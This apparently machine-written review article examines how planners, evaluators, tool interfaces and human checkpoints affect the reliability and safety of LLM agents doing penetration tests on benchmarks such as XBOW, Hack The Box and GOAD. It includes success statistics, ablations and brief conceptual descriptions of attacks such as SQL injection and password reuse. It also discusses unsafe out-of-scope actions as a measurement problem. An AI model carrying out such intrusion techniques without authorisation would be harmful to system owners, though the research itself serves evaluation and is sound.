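# How planning, tool interfaces and human checkpoints affect the reliability of LLM agents in security tasks

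## The three design choices and how reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text and code. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Since 2023 researchers have built many such agents for computer security. Some carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Others sort alerts, audit code or repair flaws. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on this work and found that researchers use the word "agent" for anything from one model with a few tools to teams of models.

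An LLM agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is made up of the prompts, tools, memory, division into roles and stopping rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. Three scaffold design choices strongly affect how a security agent behaves: how the agent plans and divides the work, how the scaffold presents tools to the model, and where a person helps, approves or watches.

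### The agent loop and the original PentestGPT

In a penetration test, the agent's environment consists of the target and the testing software. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa et al., 2026) breaks each turn of the loop into four steps. The agent acts (for example, by sending a request to a web application), receives an observation (usually text), updates its record of the test, and selects the next action. In most designs the record is a scratchpad, a growing text of earlier reasoning, tool calls and outputs that goes back into the prompt at every turn. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long test the scaffold has to summarise the scratchpad or drop parts of it. The loop stops when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its budget, which Bouchari and colleagues set at 50 iterations.

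PentestGPT, an early and influential system, was developed in response to problems with that record. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first had the chat models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard direct tests of 13 vulnerable machines while a professional tester typed in whatever the model proposed. Trials failed most often because the model lost track of earlier results, and next most often because it gave faulty commands. The models also tended to pursue their latest finding and neglect older leads.

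PentestGPT's remedy was to keep the plan separately in a fixed form, a task tree written as a nested plain-text list with a status beside each entry. It divides the work among three model sessions. A reasoning session holds the tree and updates it when a result comes in. PentestGPT then checks that only the leaves, the lowest entries, have changed, because one small action should not rewrite the whole plan. If anything higher up has changed, the model must redo the update. Next, the reasoning session lists the open tasks and picks the most promising. In one test, after a scan had found three open services, the two open tasks were to examine the web service and to check the remote-login service for known flaws. The session picked the web service. A generation session, started fresh for each task, expands the chosen task into detailed steps and turns those into commands. A parsing session condenses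 long tool output before it reaches the other two.

A person runs the command and reports what happened. They can also ask the reasoning session about the tree or tell it to change the tree.

### The range of each choice

In the simplest design, one agent does both the planning and the execution. Bouchari and colleagues' simplest configuration has a single agent that explores the target, drafts an approach and carries it out. Other designs split the work between a planner, which decides what to attempt next and in what order, and an executor, which turns a chosen step into tool calls and reads the results. The planner may write its plan once, after a first look at the target, or extend it during the run. For example, an agent in *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark of security challenges, has a planner that delegates tasks to an executor and adds steps as results return. Some scaffolds add an evaluator,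 a model that judges a proposed action before it runs and can send it back.

Larger teams divide the work further. *CTFExplorer* (2026) uses a chain of short-lived agents on each service of a target. Each agent has a small budget and adds its findings, including its failed attempts, to a shared record. After three agents have failed, a critic model suggests a change of direction. The systems that *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) analyses include a lighter division, in which a main agent plans and tests and calls a sub-agent only to write scripts. The planner can also be a search algorithm or a person instead of a language model. Dividing the work keeps each model's context short and its job narrow, but information can go missing or an error can spread at every handover. PentestGPT is in the middle of this range, with a model as planner and an executor that was half model and half human.

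Tool interfaces range from a raw shell, the text command line of an operating system, to typed functions. A shell lets the model do nearly everything a human tester could do at a keyboard, but also lets it make any syntax error. Bouchari and colleagues gave their agents two tools, one that runs any shell command and one that runs Python scripts. A typed function is a named operation with fixed fields, such as a scan that takes an address and a range of ports, and the scaffold builds the actual command from those fields. Seven of the eight representative systems that Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) classified in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* used a shell, and one used functions. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, has typed interfaces to 38 security tools, along with ready-made combinations of tools based on how expert testers work.

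A model can work even further from the command line by requesting only a high-level task and leaving the individual calls to something else. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, autonomous PentestGPT in which a supervising model can request six kinds of task: discover, enumerate, test, exploit, verify and recover. Each request names a target, an objective and a condition for completion. Ordinary program code, not a model, validates the request before an executor receives it. This step is also a good place to enforce the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the person in charge has authorised, because an address in a labelled field is much easier to check than one inside a long script.

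There are four kinds of human checkpoint, in which a person supplies steps the agent has missed, runs its commands, approves its actions beforehand, or reviews the record afterwards. The common phrase "human in the loop" obscures how much these differ in the control they give the person. PentestGPT needed a person to run every command, but in the exploratory tests Deng and colleagues told their testers to follow the model even when they saw a clear error. Lovelace and colleagues used the old system in the same way, with an operator who neither selected actions nor corrected the model, so the person was present at every step but decided almost nothing. With an approval step, the person doesn't run the commands but can refuse an action. A reviewer is too late to stop anything but can see the whole test, while an approver sees one action at a time.

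### Test settings

Most experiments use capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are deliberately vulnerable systems that each hide a secret string, the flag. Recovering the flag proves that the attack worked, so scoring needs no judgement. The most common set comes from XBOW, a company that builds automated testing tools. According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), the company hired penetration-testing firms, gave them a list of vulnerability classes and let them design the challenges. The set contains 104 small web applications, each in its own isolated container.

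Waisman argued that original challenges would stop models from reciting solutions from their training data, and asked developers not to train on them. This assurance has weakened as the challenges have remained public. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, plant a new random flag before each run, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised flag, though it can still use a memorised method. They also caution that the set leaves out much of a real engagement, including agreement on scope, adaptive defences and work across several hosts.

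Hack The Box is a training platform that offers complete vulnerable machines, and VulnHub offers similar ones for download. An agent usually has to break in and then raise its privileges to administrator, or "root". The 13 machines in the original PentestGPT benchmark came from these two platforms, and Deng and colleagues divided them into 182 sub-tasks so that partial progress would count. Many such machines have public walkthroughs, so here too a model may have memorised the solutions.

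GOAD (Game of Active Directory) imitates a company network. It has five Windows hosts in several domains under Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. An agent has to use what it learns on one host, such as a password, on another. According to Deng and colleagues (2026), a successful attack on GOAD takes five to ten linked steps, compared with one to three for a typical XBOW challenge, so GOAD requires far more planning and memory.

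All of these targets were built to be beaten, whereas a live network may contain no exploitable weakness and has real users and neighbouring systems that the test must not touch. In defensive investigations, the agent reads logs and alerts to work out what an intruder did. There is usually no flag at the end, so the evaluator needs a reference account of the incident or an expert's judgement.

### Counting successes

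The same agent can solve a challenge in one run and fail it in the next. Suppose its chance of success on a given task is p, and that runs are independent, with no memory passing from one to another. Researchers then report three quantities:

- Mean success per run, or pass@1, which is p.
- Success in at least one of k runs, or pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- Success in all k runs, or pass^k, which is p^k.

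*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work that has to succeed every time. If an agent that succeeds half the time gets three independent runs, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance of at least one success is 87.5%. The chance that all three succeed is also 12.5%. A paper could therefore report the same agent's success rate as 87.5%, 50% or 12.5%, depending on the metric. The highest figure is a fair description for a tester who can repeat a run overnight and check for a flag in the morning. For an unattended process that gets one attempt at each incident, the mean is the relevant figure, and pass^k shows whether success on a given kind of incident will repeat.

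Averages over many tasks bring in a further complication, because p differs from task to task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the mean success rate alone does not reveal these differences. Two imaginary agents make the point:

| Agent | Mean per run | At least once in three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
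| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Retries help the upper agent a great deal but do not help the lower one. Measuring this difference requires running each task repeatedly, because it cannot be calculated from the 50% mean.

Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT five times on each of ten Hack The Box machines. It captured the final flag in 17 of the 50 runs (34%). In the machine-by-machine results, it solved five machines at least once and only one all five times. (The paper's own totals for machines solved vary between four, five and six.) Deng and colleagues counted a machine as solved after a single success, on the ground that real testers may also try repeatedly.

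*τ-bench* gives estimators that turn such counts into figures for any smaller k. With c successes in n runs, pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b runs out of a. Both are then averaged over the tasks. For PentestGPT's ten machines, pass@3 is 49% and pass^3 is 16%. If PentestGPT had had the same 34% chance of success on every machine, the figures would have been about 71% and 4%. It looks much more like the lower agent in the table, because it could solve some machines but, on this evidence, not others.

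Published scores often lack the data for this kind of analysis. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run. Others report the best of several trials, which is closer to pass@k and tends to make an erratic system look more reliable than it is. Scores also depend on the number of runs. As k increases, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, so solving a task in both of two runs is an easier standard than solving it in all of five.

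Running an agent more times on the same tasks does not make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of a mean success rate over M tasks, with N runs each, into two parts. The first is the variance between tasks in the true success rate p, divided by M. The second is the average of p(1 − p)/N, also divided by M. Extra runs shrink only the second part. A hundred runs on GOAD would therefore measure an agent's success rate there very precisely, but would give little evidence of how it would do on another company network.

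### Counting unsafe actions

Nie and colleagues note that final success, such as capturing a flag, does not show whether an agent stayed within scope or respected its permissions. An action is unsafe if it is outside the scope, or if it is within scope but causes harm the operator did not accept. Finding such actions requires examining the whole run, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for agents in general.

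The rate of unsafe actions depends heavily on whether it is calculated per action or per run. Suppose 100 runs of 50 actions each include 20 unsafe actions. The per-action rate is 0.4%. The per-run rate, meaning the share of runs with at least one unsafe action, is 1% if all 20 occurred in the same run and 20% if they occurred in 20 different runs. An operator deciding whether to start a run needs the per-run rate, while the per-action rate is more useful for estimating how many alarms a filter on individual actions would raise.

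The chance that a run contains an unsafe action also depends on its length, even when the rate per action stays the same. If one action in a thousand is unsafe and actions are independent, a run of 20 actions has about a 2% chance of containing at least one unsafe action, and a run of 200 has about an 18% chance. A planner that shortens tests can thus lower the rate per run without making any single decision safer. An agent that persists for longer may solve more tasks but also cross more boundaries at the same rate per action. Where an evaluator or a person can block actions, proposed and completed actions need separate counts, or readers will attribute the effect of a good checkpoint to the model's caution.

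Neither rate includes severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures compliance per run, as the share of tasks without any violation, and scores the harm of violations separately at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Its combined safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. This score can still mislead, because an agent with minor violations in 40% of tasks and an agent with grave ones in 10% both score 0.9, though few network owners would consider them equally safe. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability average because good behaviour in 99% of cases would hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

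How far any of these rates generalizes depends on the test setting. A sealed container with a single target gives an agent almost nothing out of scope to reach, so staying in scope there is weak evidence that the agent would do so on a live network.

### Comparing systems and isolating components

When a new system with a planner beats an old one without, the planner may be the reason, but the new system will often also have a newer model, different tools or a larger budget, or have been tested on different challenges. Dhakal and colleagues name three things that comparisons of whole systems tend to conflate: the model, the general agent loop and the security-specific architecture on top. Lovelace and colleagues, for example, ran two generations of PentestGPT. The autonomous version solved two machines that the older one never finished, but the model, scaffold, degree of autonomy and memory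 had all changed, and they say they can describe the gap but not explain it.

An ablation adds or removes one component and holds the rest fixed. Deng and colleagues did this with the original PentestGPT by switching off each of its three sessions in turn, using GPT-4 throughout. Performance fell only slightly without the parsing session, which they attribute to a context window that could usually hold the raw output. The system completed 53.6% of the sub-tasks that the full version completed when the reasoning session and its tree were removed.

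The version without reasoning did worse than GPT-4 with no scaffold, because the generation session kept producing detailed steps that cluttered the conversation. Part of the loss therefore came from keeping the generation session without the reasoning session, so the loss doesn't measure the value of the task tree alone. An ablation measures what a component contributes alongside the others and with a particular model. The parsing session, for example, might have mattered far more to a model with a smaller context window.

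Ablations need repeated runs as well. Dhakal and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex twice on the XBOW set without changing anything. It solved 70 of the 104 challenges each time, but only 59 of them were the same. Twenty-two challenges were solved in only one of the two runs, so a component that appears to raise or lower the score by a few challenges in a single run may have had no effect.

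## Adding an evaluator and a planner to a single agent on thirty web challenges

Bouchari and colleagues began with a single agent, added an evaluator and then a planner, and ran each of the three designs three times on 30 challenges from the XBOW set. Ten of the challenges are easy, 16 medium and four hard, and they cover 14 classes of vulnerability. The researchers had solved all 30 by hand, so they could check where an agent went wrong as well as whether it found the flag.

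### What each component receives and can block

All three designs have the same prompt, scratchpad, shell and Python tools, and 50-step limit. The agent must give a written reason for each tool call.

In the simplest design, the executor works alone, and no other component can stop it.

The next design adds an evaluator, which scores the executor's stated reason for each action before the tool runs. If the score is low, the evaluator blocks the call and sends back written advice, and the executor tries again. The evaluator can block the same action at most three times, and then the action goes ahead. It receives each action without the record of the run, so it can catch a badly reasoned step but can't detect that the agent has already spent ten steps on the same failed approach.

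The full design adds a reconnaissance agent and a planner before the executor and the evaluator. The reconnaissance agent explores the site, and the planner uses its findings to identify the likely vulnerability and write an attack plan. Both the executor and the evaluator receive the plan. The planner can't block anything, but the evaluator can now compare each action with the plan before accepting or rejecting it.

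This evaluator would make a poor safety control. It judges whether a step is well reasoned, and an executor that persists can proceed after three rejections. A checkpoint that enforces scope must be able to block a step permanently.

### Consistency, cost and running time

With GPT-5 as the model throughout, the three designs gave these results:

| Design | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Steps per run | Cost | Time |
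|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 of 30 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 5.6 min |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 13.3 min |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 15.4 min |

Adding the evaluator and planner made the agent succeed more often on challenges it could already solve, but did not increase the number it could solve at least once. Mean success per run rose from 50% to 59%, and the share of challenges solved in all three runs rose from 40% to 53%. The extra components therefore help a tester who gets a single run, but not one who can keep the best of three. Repeating a run isn't always practical, because it multiplies the time and cost and, in a covert test, may alert the defenders (*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, 2025).

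The full design used 24% fewer steps than the executor alone and cost 34% less. Because it also succeeded more often, its cost per successful run was about 44% lower. But its running time nearly tripled, which Bouchari and colleagues attribute to the planner and evaluator running on every challenge, even simple ones. The step counts leave out the evaluator's calls, so they understate how much work the two larger designs did.

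Adding the evaluator accounted for five of the eight additional successes and $0.26 of the $0.31 saved. Adding the planner saved more steps, 4.7 per run compared with 2.8 for the evaluator. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that the planner brought the largest improvement of any component, but of these three measures, that is true only of steps. The experiment also did not test a planner without an evaluator, so it can't show what the planner would have achieved without one.

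Changing the model had a much larger effect on coverage. Using the same prompt, tools and scaffold, the executor alone solved nine of the 30 challenges at least once with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and 19 with GPT-5. GPT-4.1 cost more per challenge ($1.43) but finished in half the time. Bouchari and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 only as a lone executor, so their results don't show whether a planner would help a weaker model more.

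As a baseline, they also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with the model Opus 4.5. It also solved 19 of the 30 challenges, and they describe its performance as comparable to that of their own designs. But usage limits allowed only one run per challenge. The fair comparison is with the average number of challenges the GPT-5 designs solved in a single run, which was 15 for the executor alone, 16.7 with the evaluator and 17.7 with the planner as well. Claude Code did slightly better than all three on that measure, and more runs would probably have raised the number of challenges it solved at least once.

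One pass is weak evidence either way. When Dhakal and colleagues ran a coding agent called Pi twice on the full XBOW set with the same model and settings, it solved 58 of the 104 challenges in one pass and 46 in the other. Claude Code also ran on a different model, so its score can't show whether its scaffold was better or worse than the others.

### Whether 45 and 53 successes differ beyond chance

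A simple test of the gap between 45 and 53 treats each design's 90 runs as independent trials. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 23% of the time (p = 0.23), which is too often to rule out chance.

That test is wrong for these data because the runs are not independent trials of equal difficulty. Both designs faced the same 30 challenges, and most challenges were either always or never solved. The test treats the large differences between challenges as noise, even though they affected both designs alike.

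The challenges with mixed results, meaning those an agent solved in one or two of its three runs, give a better estimate of the noise. Each adds an estimated 1 to the variance of the agent's total number of successes, while a challenge it always or never solved adds 0. The executor had seven mixed challenges and the full design had three, so the difference between their totals has a variance of about 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. The observed difference of eight successes is 2.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p of about 0.01. This calculation is rough because it relies on only ten mixed results, but it suggests that the full design would probably beat the executor again on the same 30 challenges.

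The evidence for each component separately is much weaker, and either result could easily be luck. By the same method, the five successes that came with the evaluator amount to 1.4 standard deviations, and the three that came with the planner amount to 1.1.

Judging whether the gain would carry over to other challenges requires comparing the designs challenge by challenge. The published tables give only totals, but these limit the possible results for individual challenges. In the case most favourable to the full design, it did better on six challenges and worse on none. A sign test then gives p = 0.03, the probability that six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. If the full design did better on six and slightly worse on one, which the totals also allow, p rises to 0.125. For the rise from 12 to 16 challenges solved in all three runs, p is 0.125 even in the most favourable case.

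The consistency result is therefore promising but unproven beyond these 30 challenges. Bouchari and colleagues have released their traces, so a paired test should be possible. Dhakal and colleagues used a paired test to compare two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, on a single pass through 104 challenges. Codex solved 13 more than OpenCode, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015).

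### Rejection loops

To find out how the evaluator affected the runs, Bouchari and colleagues divided its average number of rejections by the executor's average number of steps. Without a planner, this ratio rose from 5% on easy challenges to 15% on medium and 18% on hard ones. Failed runs contained more rejections than successful ones (about seven versus three on medium challenges, for example). The researchers interpret this as a loop in which the executor proposes an action, the evaluator rejects it, and the two keep revising without making progress.

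The design makes such loops likely, because an evaluator that receives one action at a time can request a better version of a step but can't detect that the whole approach is hopeless. The rejection counts are weaker evidence of loops than they appear, because failed runs on medium challenges were also twice as long, at 44 steps against 22. The evaluator rejected 16% of steps in failed runs and 14% in successful ones, so most of the extra rejections reflect the extra steps.

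With the planner, the ratios were 11%, 15% and 13% from easy to hard, so they no longer rose steadily with difficulty. Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the planner absorbs some of the difficulty that would otherwise lead to rejections, and that rejections guided by a plan are more constructive. This may be right, but the ratios are too coarse to show it. They come from averages rounded to whole numbers. For easy challenges without a planner, the printed overall ratio is 5%, below the ratios for both solved (11%) and unsolved (6%) runs. Without rounding, it would have to lie between them. There were also only four hard challenges.

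### Unfocused enumeration

Successful runs took about 11 steps on average in every design, according to Bouchari and colleagues. Most of the reduction in steps must therefore have come from failed runs. The lone executor often used all 50 steps before failing, while the full design failed less often and stopped at around 40 steps on average when it did. The planner did more to shorten unproductive runs than to help the agent reach the flag faster.

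Bouchari and colleagues attribute the long failures to what they call "scholar-like enumeration", in which the agent works through plausible but irrelevant possibilities without prioritizing them. In one trace, the executor worked alone on a cross-site scripting challenge, where the aim is to make a web page run code supplied by the attacker. It tested the site's input filter methodically and had confirmed a gap by step 31, but it never used the gap. From step 36, it searched the site's images one by one for text that resembled a flag, at one point pursuing a meaningless fragment. It was still searching them when it reached step 50.

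Each search took little effort and was plausible on its own, since flags do sometimes turn up in odd files. An evaluator that judged these searches one at a time might well have approved many of them. A plan that named cross-site scripting as the target would have given it a reason to reject them. The trace doesn't show that a plan would have led to the flag, though, because no design solved any of the cross-site scripting challenges.

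### What the planner recognised and what no plan could fix

The planner identified the vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges. The executor and evaluator turned 19 of those plans into working attacks and failed on the other four. In the remaining seven challenges, neither the agent designs nor Claude Code recognised the vulnerability.

Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognition is the main bottleneck and that a better planner would improve performance most directly. The failure counts support this, with seven failures in recognition and four in execution. But the executor without a planner also solved 19 challenges at least once, so there is no sign that this planner helped the agent recognise anything it would otherwise have missed in all three runs. The planner seems to have made recognition more reliable, which fits the rise in consistency.

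The cross-site scripting challenges show the limits of planning most clearly. The planner recognised all three, but the agent failed them because the attack requires a browser to display the page and run the code inside it, and the agent's shell and Python scripts did not provide one. These challenges were three of the four execution failures, and a better plan would not have helped with any of them.

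The race-condition challenge required two or more actions at almost the same moment, but the designs could only perform one action at a time. Claude Code could in principle have started several sub-agents in parallel, but it did not recognise that the challenge required this.

Some injection challenges failed instead because the record of requests and responses filled the context window and the model lost track. In a blind SQL injection, the attacker can't read the database directly and has to infer its contents from small differences in the site's responses. This takes many requests, each of which depends on the last answer. A small program that handled these requests outside the model's context might help more than a better plan.

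Business-logic flaws are mistakes in what an application allows users to do, such as letting them skip a step in a purchase. On challenges with these flaws, the agents kept looking for familiar technical errors and did not work out what the application was meant to do, so the planner had no correct idea to base a plan on. A browser or parallel tool would not have solved these challenges.

The "19/30 ceiling" that Bouchari and colleagues describe applies only to the designs, tools and models they tested. Narisetty and Kore (2026) report in *Mako* that their company's agent captured a new random flag on each of the 104 XBOW challenges. Outsiders can't check this result because Narisetty and Kore have withheld the tools and the attack details. They also built or improved about 50 tools during the campaign, partly in response to failures on the same challenges, so the result is weak evidence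 of success on unfamiliar targets. If the flags are genuine, however, an agent with suitable tools can solve the challenges that none of Bouchari and colleagues' designs solved.

### Four hundred runs against one target

Three runs per challenge give only a rough picture of how much an unchanged agent varies. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured that variation directly, with 100 runs of each of four models against the same server. The server was a honeypot, a machine set up to be attacked, with three weak services: a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a guessable password, and a file server that let anyone in. The prompt and scaffold stayed the same, and each run had up to 25 iterations. Out of 100 runs, each model broke into this many services:

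| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

Qwen declared the job finished too early in 52 runs. GPT-4o-mini never failed completely, but it ran out of iterations before breaking into everything in 23 runs and stopped too soon in 21. Gemini usually either succeeded fully or stopped after its first scan. More iterations might help GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen seems to need a check on whether the job is complete.

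Claude's figure reflects a server outage more than the model's ability. During its runs, Anthropic's servers were overloaded and rejected 91 of 1,135 calls. Erdem's scaffold did not retry them, so 39 runs ended short of full success. An earlier draft of the paper had counted these errors as safety refusals by the model. In the 58 runs without such errors, Claude broke into all three services every time.

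An outage can also distort a comparison between two designs if one is tested after the other. Claude's success rate against the web shop fell from 84% in its first 50 runs to 54% in its last 50, with no change to the agent. If the first 50 runs had tested an old design and the last 50 a new one, the new design would have looked much worse. Alternating runs of the two designs would spread the effect of an outage across both.

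The paths varied even more than the outcomes. Erdem reduced each run to its sequence of phases, such as scanning, attacking the web shop and attacking the login. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different sequences in 100 runs, Qwen 69 and Gemini 48. This was despite a prompt that laid out the phases in order and a scaffold that urged the model on whenever it repeated itself or stalled. Claude's 28 sequences are not comparable, because the outage cut runs short and because Erdem had accidentally left Claude at a temperature of 1.0 and set the others to 0.3. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.)

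Another difference between the models shows how easily the effect of a hidden scaffold feature can be mistaken for an effect of the model. Qwen found a password on the file server and tried it on the remote login in 57% of runs, GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, and Claude and Gemini never did. Memory might explain Qwen's result, because Qwen had its full conversation history while the other three kept only about the last five exchanges. But history length alone can't explain why GPT-4o-mini differed from Claude and Gemini. GPT-4o-mini usually attacked the file server first, however, and might have used the password while it was still in its history.

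### Why identical agents diverge

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* examined 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that scores varied from run to run even at temperature 0, partly because of tiny numerical differences in how servers process requests. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), until the agent proposed to "search for" a piece of code in one and "check" the source in the other. As a result, their first commands differed, and only one of the runs solved the task.

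*Agentic Security* (2026) reports that two customers of a scanning system got different numbers of findings from unchanged code, and offers a simple model of the problem. If a run contains L decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way again, two runs agree on every decision with a probability of at most κ^L. With κ at 0.95, that limit is 21% for 30 decisions and 60% for ten. The paper therefore argues that giving the LLM fewer decisions makes an agent's results far more consistent than lowering the temperature does. This argument depends on temperature having little effect on κ, because halving the chance that each decision differs has almost the same effect in the formula as halving the number of decisions.

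A plan might improve consistency by settling the general direction once, so that the executor doesn't have to choose it again at every step. But two runs can have the same outcome even if some of their decisions differ. In Erdem's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's 56 fully successful runs each followed a different sequence of phases. This variation matters little to a tester who wants the flag, but it makes the job harder for a defender who hopes to recognise an attack by its usual sequence.

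### How many runs a comparison needs

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. With 30 runs, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points either way, and with 100 it is about 10. By Erdem's estimate, 30 runs per model are enough to detect large differences, such as 75% against 35%, but medium differences need closer to 100. Earlier studies of LLM attackers typically used one to ten runs.

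Scaffold components tend to have smaller effects than that. Detecting a rise from 50% to 59% on a single target, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level, would take about 490 runs of each design. Running both designs on the same set of challenges needs far fewer runs when most results are stable. If the true differences match those Bouchari and colleagues observed, about four passes over the 30 challenges would be enough to distinguish the full design from the lone executor. Distinguishing the designs with and without the planner would take about 21 passes, or 630 runs of each.

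Using more challenges also makes scores vary less from one pass to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which used 500 coding tasks, a typical agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between passes. At that level, nine passes per agent are enough to detect a two-point improvement, and 36 are enough to detect a one-point improvement. The mixed results for the executor alone on 30 challenges imply a standard deviation of about five points, so detecting a two-point improvement there would take roughly a hundred passes.

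## Thirteen penetration-testing frameworks compared with plain coding agents

Bouchari and colleagues changed a single agent piece by piece, and their planner seemed to make it more consistent. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng and colleagues instead compared finished systems, running 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks and two general coding agents on the same 22 XBOW challenges. More than 15 people then spent over four months reading about 1,500 logs from these and some follow-up experiments.

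### Scores and models

Each system attempted each challenge twice, with a fresh target and an empty history each time. A run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct flag. A success earned two points on the nine easy challenges, three on the nine medium ones and five on the four hard ones. Over two runs, a perfect system would score 36 + 54 + 40 = 130 points.

All the frameworks used DeepSeek-V3.2. The two baselines were the coding agents Claude Code and Kimi CLI, each with a short prompt and the same set of tools. They appear to have used DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main comparison too, since Peng and colleagues attribute both baselines' results to it in their later analysis. However, Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, and Peng and colleagues at one point call it a "cross-backbone" control, which suggests a different model. Step limits varied because most frameworks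 kept their own defaults.

The points also reveal how many runs succeeded at each level:

| System | Agents | Score | Easy (of 18) | Medium (of 18) | Hard (of 8) | All (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Several | 88 | 18 | 14 | 2 | 34 |
| LuaN1ao | Several | 83 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 30 |
| XBow-Competition | One | 77 | 17 | 11 | 2 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | Several | 77 | 14 | 13 | 2 | 29 |
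| Kimi CLI (baseline) | One | 72 | 17 | 11 | 1 | 29 |
| Claude Code (baseline) | One | 69 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 27 |
| Tinyctfer | One | 68 | 17 | 8 | 2 | 27 |
| CyberStrike | One | 55 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 23 |
| newmapta | Several | 54 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 23 |
| H-Pentest | Several | 48 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Cruiser | Several | 42 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| CHYing | Several | 40 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| sub-agent-autopt | Several | 32 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
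| VulnBot | Several | 27 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| PentestGPT (adapted) | Several | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

(The paper's table of running times lists slightly different successes for Kimi CLI, which would give it 76 points.)

Only four of the 13 frameworks scored higher than the two coding agents. PentestGPT came last with a score of 18, but an open-source project had modified the tested version to run without a person, so the score is weak evidence of how the original design would perform with a human tester.

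### How much of the ranking is chance

Giving harder challenges more weight exaggerates the differences between some systems. SickHackShark and Kimi CLI each succeeded in 29 runs, but SickHackShark scored five points more because more of its successes came on harder challenges. A single lucky run on a hard challenge is worth the same five points.

With only two runs per challenge, luck can change the results a lot. When Dhakal and colleagues ran three coding agents twice each on the full XBOW set, each agent had mixed results (one success and one failure) on 21% to 25% of challenges. If the systems here varied as much, each would have had mixed results on about five of the 22 challenges. The difference between two systems' totals would then have a standard deviation of about three successful runs. These estimates are rough because the model and the selection of challenges were different.

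By that measure, CTFSOLVER's lead of five successes over Kimi CLI could easily be luck. Its lead of seven over Claude Code is harder to attribute to luck, but the best of 13 frameworks will usually have had some good luck. Kimi CLI's lead of 20 successes over PentestGPT is far too large to be chance. The experiment therefore separates the strong systems from the weak ones but can't rank the top seven.

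### What a security framework adds to a coding agent

Two of the frameworks are built on the baseline coding agents, which allows a closer comparison than the overall ranking. Tinyctfer runs on Claude Code and succeeded in 27 runs, the same number as Claude Code with a simple prompt. XBow-Competition runs on Kimi CLI and succeeded in 30 runs, compared with 29 for the baseline.

The second pair is the cleaner comparison, because the Kimi baseline had XBow-Competition's tools but not its library of security skills. When Peng and colleagues removed the library from XBow-Competition, its score fell from 77 to 71, one point below the baseline's 72. In both comparisons, the score was five or six points higher with the library, a difference that could still be due to chance.

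Tinyctfer did worse than the baseline on medium challenges, with eight successes to the baseline's 12. Its rules required the model to test vulnerabilities by writing a Python script, while the baseline could send a request from the terminal and read the reply immediately. On one cross-site scripting challenge, the site's reply showed which character its filter had rejected. The baseline kept that reply in its history, but Tinyctfer recorded only that the attempt had been blocked, so its model had less information for choosing the next attempt.

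Dhakal and colleagues also found little benefit from security instructions. They gave Codex two security prompts, and neither raised its score above what it achieved with the default prompt. However, they found signs that specialised frameworks can improve results.

Web challenges suit coding agents especially well. Dhakal and colleagues point out that much of the work is ordinary programming, in which the agent sends requests, tries variations in a loop and searches the replies for patterns. Peng and colleagues tested only web applications and left out challenges they considered pure puzzles. An agent that does well on web challenges might still lose track of passwords and permissions on a network of several hosts.

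### Single agents and teams

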